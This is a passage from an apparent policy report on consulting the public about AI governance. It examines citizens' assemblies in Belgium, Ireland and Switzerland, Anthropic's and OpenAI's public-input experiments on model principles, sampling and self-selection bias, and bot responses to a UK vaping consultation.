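Belgium's government held its panel while it chaired the Council of the EU. It asked members how AI should develop in Europe, what the risks and opportunities are, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members' strongest theme was keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in decisions made with AI. When the stakes are high, as in medical diagnosis or loan decisions, they wanted people involved throughout the process, not just at the end.

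On defence, the panel insisted that humans stay responsible for what machines do in war. But it could accept a decision made by a machine if people contributed to the input and controlled the data. That leaves open whether a person must approve each attack, which anyone drafting a rule would need to settle.

Three of the panel's other ideas bear on how governments might control powerful models:

- The EU should be able to force a company to withdraw an AI system from the European market if someone misuses it or the company breaks European rules.
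- The EU should be able to check the data used to train models.
- The EU should lead the way to global agreements on AI, with willing countries signing first and others joining later, as happened with landmines.

The members recognised that global agreements might slow Europe down and help its rivals, so they weighed a drawback of their own proposal, as considered input requires. They concluded that Europe must strike a balance, but did not say what a minister should give up when the two aims conflict.

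Ireland's jury produced the most specific advice. IPPOSI, which brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, organised it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jurors wanted a regulator, established by law, to set standards for AI in healthcare, license its users and punish breaches. They also wanted a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public, and contingency plans in health services for when AI systems fail. The jurors believed that AI should "always work alongside humans, never replacing them". Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025) reports that they also supported the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision.

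The jury had fewer members than the other two groups, but its subject was much narrower, which probably helped. The Belgian organisers, by contrast, asked for a vision instead of recommendations. Their panel admitted that the economy and the power of large companies was too broad a topic for it to reach a fully developed view, and it proposed a separate panel on it.

A web search found no citizens' assembly devoted to catastrophic risk or loss of control, though one may exist. A case book launched in July 2026 covers more than 80 processes that consulted the public about AI in the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The Swiss result suggests that organisers who want advice on loss of control would have to include it in the question. Members free to choose their topics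 may give it only a paragraph, even where most of the public is worried about it.

### Who picks the witnesses

Assembly members spend longer with the organisers than people in a poll do, which gives the organisers more chances to steer them. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe how organisers steered an assembly in Belgium. They attended all three of its weekends, took notes and interviewed organisers.

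The panel received no briefing at the start, because the organisers wanted discussion to begin from what members already thought and felt about AI. Members did get demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and a list of books, films and television series, including a book by the president of Microsoft and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or critical campaign groups. When a member began to ask why a session on defence had left out Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

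Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers found the members too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. One of the panel's main results is therefore hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 before the panel to 3.8 after it, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this as a sign that panels transform people's attitudes, but it may equally reflect which experts the members heard from last.

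Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", using a panel to make existing policy look as if it has public support. The panel's text only partly supports the charge. Its members wanted the EU to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as high-risk, contrary to the AI Act, which Belgium had just helped to negotiate. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU admitted that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act. The panel also devoted one of its nine messages to the environment, called monopolies a possible danger to democracy and suggested exploring a universal basic income, although Petit and Oleart write that it gave little attention to social and environmental effects.

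Their criticism of the question is more persuasive. By asking how AI should develop, the organisers assumed that it would. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* gives the full text of a more open question, which a jury of 30 Australians worked on. The jurors considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they could answer "none". An assembly on frontier AI would need a similarly open question for its members to be free to conclude that companies should not build some models at all.

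In Switzerland the organisers and the experts overlapped. Salathé worked for the centre that organised and helped fund the assembly, and he spoke on both days of the first weekend. Members then called for lasting public funding for AI research in one of their 20 proposals, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. There is no evidence that he lobbied for this, and 57 percent of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Members gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But they could judge only what they heard, and a speaker with no stake in research funding might have raised doubts they had not considered.

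Organisers can reduce the risk by sharing control. In Ireland an independent panel oversaw the process, and RTÉ reported before the jurors met that they would be able to cross-examine the expert witnesses. Belgium also had an oversight committee, but the experts still changed before the last weekend. Letting members call their own witnesses would be a stronger safeguard, provided they knew enough about the debate to notice who was missing.

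### What happens when an assembly meets online

The Irish jury heard from experts in six online sessions, then met for a weekend in Tallaght, near Dublin, to draft and vote on recommendations. Jurors agreed 19 there and settled the other six by online vote in December. This let them learn over several weeks without travelling each time and hold the hardest negotiations in person.

The European Commission went further in 2023 with a panel of 150 people from across the EU on "virtual worlds", or simulated online environments. The panel met for three weekends, the second of them in a virtual world, where members moved around as avatars. Interpreters let members speak the European language they preferred throughout the panel. Petit and Oleart, who also observed this panel, recall that a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse on the second day of the final weekend, after using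 a virtual world for an entire session. They blame late and thin information more than the online format. Experts did not answer the members' first questions until the end of the opening weekend, when a comedy troupe also gave joke answers to them.

These cases cannot show whether either group would have done better in person throughout. In the Finnish and Nepalese trials of deliberative polls, opinions changed by similar amounts online and face to face, but those participants only had to answer a survey, which is a different task from agreeing on a sentence with 23 other people.

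Only three of the 60 Belgians dropped out over three weekends, whereas online events often lose people who signed up. To keep attendance high, the Belgian organisers telephoned every member beforehand, provided childcare and offered hotel rooms to anyone who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. But having to give up whole weekends deters many people from volunteering. In Switzerland, 44 percent of those who answered the survey had a degree, compared with 49 percent of those willing to attend for four days. The Swiss organisers corrected for this in the final draw, but they could choose only from people who had volunteered.

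### Small groups, high costs and slow results

With 40 members, each person is 2.5 percent of the assembly. Jura supplied 20 percent of the Swiss members and Neuchâtel 7.5 percent, and the EPFL AI Center warns that a few refusals can produce such differences. One persuasive speaker could also matter much more in a group this size than among the 1,545 people in Meta's 2023 forum. The organisers would have to run a second assembly on the same question to find out how much the proposals depended on who took part.

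A citizens' assembly would be expensive. Each Belgian who completed the panel received €320, or about €18,000 in total for the 57 who finished. These fees were probably a small part of the cost, because the government also needed interpreters, facilitators, catering and three outside firms to run the 60-person panel. A comment page can collect thousands of responses for less money, though officials then have to read them.

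Assemblies are also slow. The Belgian organisers posted their invitations on 9 January 2024 and presented the results on 25 May. The EU's institutions had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's advice on deepfakes came too late to affect the negotiations. The Irish jury first met in September 2024, and its report appeared the following February. A full national assembly in Ireland can take longer. The one on drugs use met from April to October 2023 and made 36 recommendations, according to the Health Research Board's *The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use* (2024).

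An assembly therefore cannot help a government decide within days whether to block a particular model, but it could work out in advance how much risk people are willing to accept. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes this task as well suited to slow deliberation. The Belgian organisers left out explanations of how the technology works, on the grounds that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". An assembly on frontier AI could not leave out all such explanations, because its members would need to know how reliable a test for dangerous abilities is before deciding what should happen when a model fails it.

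### Plans for national and global assemblies

Ireland may be the next country to hold a national citizens' assembly on AI. A committee of its parliament, the Oireachtas, recommended one on AI policy and ethics among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The report also proposed advisory panels of young, older and disabled people for the country's new AI office (Holmes, *'Immediate, co-ordinated' approach to AI needed across government*).

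The committee repeated its call in a second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action" and cited estimates that AI could affect up to 40 percent of Irish jobs. His party's press release, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (Fine Gael, 2026), gives the subject as AI, digitalisation and technology, which is even broader than the Belgian panel's. Frontier AI risk would have to share the members' time with jobs, schools and online safety. The assembly was then still only a recommendation. A day later, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) announced a similar recommendation to the Scottish and British governments.

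The case for a global assembly is that AI crosses borders and most of the world has little say in how it is governed. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, interviewed specialists and held workshops on the idea in mid-2024. The resulting report, Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out a range of options for including people affected by AI in decisions about it, without settling on one. Any such assembly would face a difficulty that a national one does not, because there is no world government to adopt its recommendations.

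By 2026 the plan had become more decentralised. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) proposes that communities around the world hold their own assemblies and feed the results into international meetings. The organisers of those meetings would schedule "docking points", which are sessions for hearing and responding to the assemblies' conclusions. The main targets are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Transnational assemblies would remain part of the plan.

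The UN already asks for written views. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the UN received more than 1,500 submissions before the July meeting, and that most groups other than governments ranked safety first. As in national consultations, contributors don't have to respond to one another.

Supporters of the citizens' track hope that hundreds of community assemblies will report to the next Global Dialogue. Connected by Data (2026) said on 31 July that the group was designing a unit to run the project and looking for an organisation to host it, but that the next steps had no dedicated budget.

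## What have AI companies asked the public, and what did they change?

An AI company can pay for its own public consultation and use the answers in its next model, whereas supporters of a global citizens' track have to find money and then persuade governments to act on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with such consultations since 2023. Most of their questions concerned how a chatbot should answer people, so the results bear only indirectly on frontier AI risk. But both companies published enough detail for outsiders to trace some of the public's answers into the rules for their models.

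### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, or constitution. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, then picks the one that better fits one of the principles. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco non-profit, trained one model on principles from the public and another on the company's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

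A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. Participants then used a version of Polis to suggest how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired directly by Anthropic's principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.

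The researchers reworded some statements and removed those they considered duplicate, hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could now contact the police, so a company repeating the experiment would have to let people vote on that statement.

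Polis found two opinion groups and scored each statement by its support across both. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted two lists of similar length so that they could compare the models fairly and reduce the risk of training failing. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the statements scored below it. The researchers acknowledge that other cut-offs were possible.

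Finally, they merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

### How the two constitutions differed

About half of the ideas in the public's list and Anthropic's list overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. The public's principles also tended to describe what a model should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what a model should avoid.

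Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains the public's list of principles and Anthropic's own in full. A few of the public's principles come close to addressing loss of control over AI. One favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", and another favours the response less likely to threaten humanity. Anthropic's list covers this in much more detail, with principles against self-preservation, self-replication and any desire for power. Neither list mentions weapons or hacking.

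The public's principles also conflict with each other. One favours answers that go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another forbids advice on how to commit unlawful acts. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model can't follow both. Nobody asked the participants which principle should take priority, and Huang and colleagues admit that they left such trade-offs to the model.

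The principles therefore fall short of considered input as this report defines it. Participants could read each other's statements but not discuss them, and the researchers did not show them how a principle would change a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest both discussion and such demonstrations as improvements.

### What the public's principles did to the model

The researchers gave the two models the same data and training steps, and changed only the constitution. The table shows the results.

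| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (higher is better) | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The differences between the two models in ability and helpfulness are too small to matter. In the bias test, researchers ask a model questions that give too little information to answer and check whether it relies on a stereotype. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on that subject. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each list of principles, so another pair might have differed by more or less.

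Raters also judged how harmful the models were. The scores differed by 22 points, which means people would prefer one model to the other about 53 percent of the time. The paper uses both "harmlessness" and "harmfulness" for this score, so it is unclear which model did better.

Another test compared the models' answers on political questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The model with the public's principles resembled every group slightly less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public wanted an impartial chatbot, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, so a company cannot tell whether a model follows the public's wishes by comparing its opinions with theirs. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model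 followed its principles.

The experiment had a small effect on the models that Anthropic sells. With Claude 3 in 2024, the company added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it credited to the experiment. This was one of 75 principles, though it reflects one of the clearest differences between the two lists.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues and external reviewers for their feedback. The company has since begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders, which it hopes might inform the constitution and the behaviour it tests Claude for. People who have studied ethics for decades can offer considered input, but a group chosen for its expertise does not represent the public.

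### OpenAI's grants for democratic input

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing grants for other people to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It later gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the teams learned.

A team called Collective Dialogues worked with Americans on guidelines for what AI assistants should say about sensitive subjects. Every guideline won the support of more than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. But in each session, a majority vote overruled a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

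The Recursive Public project also looked for proposals that opposing groups would strongly support. Recursive Public and another team, Deliberation at Scale, worked with a municipal government and held roundtables. They found interest in using AI to improve democratic processes, but also caution about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

Many teams found that opinions often shifted, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI's list of lessons gives no figures, so the shifts may partly reflect chance differences between groups of participants. If individuals did change their minds that quickly, many of them probably had no settled view, which is what Fishkin would expect of raw opinion. OpenAI concluded that a consultation should be deep enough to identify people's more lasting values, and sensitive enough or repeated often enough to detect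 changes. A company that consults the public only once could build temporary opinions into a model that millions of people then use for months.

After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public input and build it into its models. In the team's early pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, these studies "directly informed some modifications" to the company's rules, although they did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

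### Ranking answers for the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company compared those rules with the views of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI then told one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to those rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

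The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret them differently. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants could not object to rules that the prompts didn't cover.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read people's preferences and drafted changes. In the other, a model drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to people's own. The researcher picked up subtleties that the automated method missed, such as the value people placed on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that it had understood them.

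Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a page by a company that sells AI services to businesses, summarises three of OpenAI's decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing permission |
| Let a model tailor political content to particular people or groups | Refused | Someone could target individuals on a large scale |
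| Let consenting adults ask for erotica | Deferred | OpenAI supported the idea but needed more research and better safeguards |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The adopted wording appears in the 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which still forbids targeted political persuasion and, in most contexts, erotica. In one of its examples, a model criticises "conversion therapy" for lacking scientific validity. The example fits the disagreement over pseudoscience, but OpenAI does not say there whether it came from the exercise.

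OpenAI also adopted other changes, but the one on political content was modest because its rules already allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience. OpenAI rejected or postponed both proposals that would have relaxed its rules more substantially. Self-interest does not fully explain these decisions, because allowing erotica could have attracted paying customers.

OpenAI defends the refusal on the grounds that participants judged one answer at a time. Someone might reasonably like a political message written for voters of their own age without considering what would happen if a campaign sent millions of such messages. That is a good reason not to adopt participants' initial preferences automatically. But OpenAI could have explained the danger to the participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would. Because it did not, nobody knows whether they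 would have agreed with the refusal.

OpenAI did better at reporting back than the governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied. It published its reasons for turning proposals down, while those governments did not explain what they had done with the comments.

### Collecting people's reasons

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. Participants in the same study also rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer to each prompt, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned this material into a public dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

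In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal risks and avoid repeating the stereotype. They also wanted a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which are hard to combine.

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

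average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The second term gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but a criterion with 16 ratings counts only twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average. The researchers then asked 982 people to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75 percent of comparisons.

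Officials or engineers can examine the reasons behind written criteria, which makes them closer to considered input than votes. But participants never saw each other's criteria, so the person who wanted a moral objection did not have to answer the person who wanted neutrality. Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset as a research tool and stress that it reflects the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Publishing it does not commit OpenAI to changing a model.

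### Influence of the Meta and agent forums

The deliberative polls that Meta supported gave participants more time and information than either OpenAI or Anthropic did. The polls also produced usable advice, such as letting people approve an agent's riskier actions. The results show what participants wanted but can't show whether a company changed a product in response.

CIP, a partner in the 2025 forum on AI agents, described the plan beforehand in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. CIP promised that the organisers would publish the findings and discuss them in open webinars, but did not say that the six companies involved had agreed to act on the findings, or to explain why if they didn't.

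Outsiders need such an explanation to judge the forum's influence. Suppose DoorDash, one of the six, makes an agent ask for approval before it places an order. The company might have listened to the participants, or it might just want to avoid paying refunds. A list of proposals with a decision and a reason for each, like OpenAI's, would help outsiders tell which.

### A survey of 52,000 Americans

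Anthropic has also asked the general public for its views without having participants deliberate. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over across the United States. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June as the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey it plans to repeat.

Job loss worried 64 percent of respondents, more than any other harm. People were generally more concerned about misuse of AI, including crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about AI "going rogue". Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The highest was 43 percent, for independent experts.

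Anthropic asked what would best ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest, which is closer to frontier AI risk than anything in the Model Spec exercise. Respondents could choose three answers. Holding companies legally liable for harm came first with 47 percent, followed by putting safety before growth with 44 percent. Independent watchdogs with real power were chosen by 29 percent, and slowing development for safety by 27 percent.

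With so many respondents, the survey's national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points. But respondents got no briefing, so the survey doesn't show what they would think if they had. As with the *Transformer* poll on a slowdown, a legislator can't tell which policy people had in mind when they chose safety over growth.

Surveys have an advantage over experiments with volunteers who already know about AI, because they can include people who never use it. Anthropic's survey found that 70 percent of people who don't use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who use it at work every day. Anthropic has also interviewed 81,000 Claude users with an automated interviewer, but their answers cannot show what non-users think.

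When Anthropic published the survey, it pointed to its recent proposals for mandatory independent testing of frontier models and for government power to block or recall dangerous ones. It called the proposals "relevant to these findings", which is weaker than saying the findings led to them. Anthropic had announced the proposals before it released the results.

### The case for starting with chatbots

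The companies have sensible reasons for beginning with chatbot behaviour. OpenAI argues that no single institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and that defaults matter because they shape what most people see. Many of these choices have no technically correct answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a more intelligent model would still need guidance on which values to put first. Ordinary people can also compare two replies to a grieving user without knowing how a language model works.

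Chatbot rules are also easy to test in experiments. Anthropic could train two models that differed only in their principles and measure the result, which nobody could do with two versions of a national AI law. Mistakes in chatbot rules are also fairly easy to correct. A company can rewrite a bad rule about political jokes, but it cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI itself says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice than its exercise provided.

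These arguments justify starting with chatbots, but not limiting consultations to them. The agent forum moved on to questions about human approval, and a 2023 exercise in ranking AI risks came closer still to frontier AI. But none of the exercises that changed Claude's principles or the Model Spec included a question about when a company should refuse to build or release a model.

### Decisions that stay inside the companies

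OpenAI's public exercise concerned only the Model Spec, which covers how models behave in everyday use. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, covers the risks of frontier models and the safeguards they require.

Even within the Model Spec, the public has less influence over the rules closest to frontier AI risk, where the possible harm is greatest. The document ranks instructions by authority, and the ban on detailed help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons has the highest rank. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for higher-ranked rules. There is a good case for this, since a majority vote should not be enough to make a model help with a nerve agent.

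Company staff make the final decision in every case. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, similarly argues that under Anthropic's constitution, "Anthropic decides". It adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when legislatures and the public should still be debating them. Huang and colleagues warned of a related danger, that their own experiment could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input into how companies are run and governed.

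Companies also have a financial interest in which questions they leave out. A principle on disability costs Anthropic almost nothing, while a rule that delayed its next model by six months could lose it customers. This is a reason not to let companies choose all the questions, though it doesn't prove that any company avoided asking about such a rule for financial reasons.

In its report on the grants, OpenAI thanked the political theorist Hélène Landemore for her help. Her *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. An independent assembly could ask whether AI development should slow down, but it would lose the main advantage of a company experiment, that the organiser can put the answer into practice.

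A company could test the idea without waiting for a global assembly. Before its next release, it could brief a random sample of people on an unclear result from a test of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Experts could argue for and against delaying the release, and the company could then ask participants how long it should wait for better evidence. It could promise in advance to publish its decision and its reasons, including the downsides of a delay.

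## Whom do the participants represent, and are the responses real?

In a random sample, the organiser draws names by chance from a list that covers the whole population, so each person has a known probability of selection. Few consultations on AI have come close to this, because most participants chose to write in, signed up with a survey firm or accepted an invitation that most people refused. Online organisers also have to check that participants are real people.

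### A worked example of self-selection

Suppose a ministry opens a comment page on frontier AI risk in a country of 1 million adults, 20 percent of whom are very worried about it. One in 100 of the very worried people writes in, but only one in 1,000 of the others. The ministry receives 2,000 comments from very worried people and 800 from everyone else. The very worried therefore send about 71 percent of the comments, although they are a fifth of the population. The general formula is:

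share of responses = (*p* × *k*) / (*p* × *k* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the group's share of the population and *k* is how many times as likely its members are to respond as everyone else. In the example, that gives (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8), or 0.71.

More responses would not make the share more accurate. If better publicity made everybody ten times as likely to write, the ministry would receive 28,000 comments and the share would still be 71 percent. The ministry cannot correct the figure either, because it sees only the comments and does not know *p* or *k*. It would get the same result from a country in which 71 percent of people were very worried and everyone was equally likely to write.

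A 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping shows how far respondents can differ in age from the population. The government proposed a lifelong ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, so the oldest people affected were 14. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (UK government, 2024) reports that 45 of the 27,025 individuals whose responses were analysed were 13 or 14 years old. This age group made up 0.2 percent of those respondents and 2.4 percent of the population. People aged 35 to 54 sent 48 percent of the responses but made up 26 percent of the population. People aged 75 or over sent 2.4 percent of the responses, although they were 8.7 percent of the population.

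Self-selected comments are still useful when it doesn't matter how many people hold a view. The warning to NTIA about the biological model Evo would have been just as valuable if nobody else in the country had shared the concern.

### Sampling error

A random sample can also mislead, through bad luck. Statisticians express the likely size of this error as a margin, which for 95 percent confidence is:

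margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

This time *p* is the share of the sample that holds a view, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. In that case, it is about 4 percentage points for a random sample of 500 and about 15 for one of 40, the size of the Swiss assembly.

If 60 percent of a group of 500 people want a regulator to be able to block AI models, support in the population is probably between 56 and 64 percent. With a group of 40, support could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, so the result does not establish that a majority agrees. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

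Quotas can reduce the error a little if traits such as age and education correlate with opinions. But the formula also assumes that members' answers are independent, which they no longer are after four days of talking to each other.

The margin-of-error formula does not work for self-selected groups. It gives a margin of 1 point for the 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan, but that figure is meaningless because the commenters were not randomly selected.

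### Quota samples from online panels

Survey firms often recruit volunteers to a panel whose members answer many questionnaires over time. For each survey, the firm picks members so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex, which prevents the most obvious imbalances. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) explain in *Public opinion trends in American society* that the firm cannot know whether it has chosen all the quotas that matter. For instance, American men and women differ in how confident they are that they understand politics but not in how often they vote, so a quota for sex matters for a question about that confidence but hardly for one about voting. Firms also need good population figures for a trait before they can set a quota for it.

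The usual quotas do not cover some traits, such as enthusiasm for technology. Some teams funded by OpenAI grants found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, so the resulting principles cannot represent their views, no matter how well the sample met its quotas.

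According to Druckman and colleagues, experiments on volunteer panels often find effects in the same direction as experiments on random samples, but the panels are a poorer guide to how many people hold an opinion. If this also applies to deliberation, Meta's 2023 forum gives better evidence that discussion makes Brazilians more wary of chatbots secretly using past conversations than it does that 30 percent of informed Brazilians would accept the practice.

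### Why refusals weaken a lottery

People invited by lottery still choose whether to accept. About 2.5 percent of the Swiss assembly's letters produced a volunteer, compared with about 7 percent of the Belgian panel's. Fewer than 1 percent of Taiwan's text messages produced a valid reply.

Refusals don't bias the sample if the people who refuse think like those who accept. But if very worried people make up 20 percent of the population and are only twice as likely as everyone else to accept, they will make up a third of the volunteers. Quotas for age and education would not remove this excess unless worry varied with those traits. The Swiss organisers also balanced the sample by political views.

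Refusals are also a problem for well-funded surveys. Druckman and colleagues report that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study based on random samples, fell from 75 percent in 1976 to 45 percent in 2024. Another such study, the American National Election Studies, was off by about 5.7 points on the 2024 presidential vote, and surveys of volunteers were at least as accurate. One likely cause of the error is that Trump's supporters were less willing to take part, and weighting the answers did not fully correct for this.

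Druckman and colleagues point out that random samples are still usually more accurate than volunteer panels. A lottery also gives the organiser a list of everyone invited, which a comment page does not provide. Staff could use the list to return to some of the people who refused, ask them one question about AI, and compare their answers with those of the people who accepted.

| Recruitment | What the results can support | What they cannot support |
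|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | A fact, argument or objection that officials had missed | Any estimate of how many people hold a view |
| Quota sample from an online panel | The direction in which information or discussion moves opinion, and a rough estimate of national opinion | Exact percentages, or the views of people unlike those who join panels |
| Sortition with quotas | The conclusions of a varied group, including people who would not have come forward unprompted | Precise percentages if the group is small, or the views of people unlike those who accept |

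### People who are absent or silent

Most of the teams funded by OpenAI had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. OpenAI gives no figures for how many people this left out. Anthropic's survey of Americans found that people who did not use AI worried more about job loss, which is indirect evidence that such gaps matter. However, some people who don't use AI are online, so the survey does not measure the views of people who are offline.

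Postal invitations can reach people without the internet, but an online event excludes them unless the organiser lends them equipment and helps them use it. An in-person assembly avoids this problem but is harder to attend for people who have difficulty travelling.

Language can exclude people even after they join a consultation. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions online and in person, but its speech-recognition tools handled Tagalog and other major Philippine languages badly, which made transcription difficult. Analysts who rely on automatic transcripts could therefore lose the reasons speakers of these languages gave, while keeping those of English speakers.

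Dropout ranged from three of the 60 Belgian panel members to more than half of the people in the Indian poll that Serban describes. Dropout can be mistaken for persuasion. If 100 people start a discussion with 50 supporters of a ban, and 20 opponents leave, support rises from 50 to 63 percent without anyone changing their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

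People who attend may still have little say, which is the reason the Belgian panel member gave for abstaining. Stanford's platform already detects who is silent, so its operators should be able to publish speaking time by sex, age and education. Outsiders could then see whether, for example, graduates did most of the talking in a session on frontier AI.

### Automated responses about disposable vapes

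Britain's consultation on smoking and vaping received 118,756 responses, and the health department flagged 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as the work of bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises a study of the episode that Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published in October 2026.

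Almost all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), an article on the study, reports that 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted the flagged responses. After the department removed them, 79.6 percent of the remaining respondents supported restrictions. Those respondents were still self-selected, so the second figure does not measure public support either.

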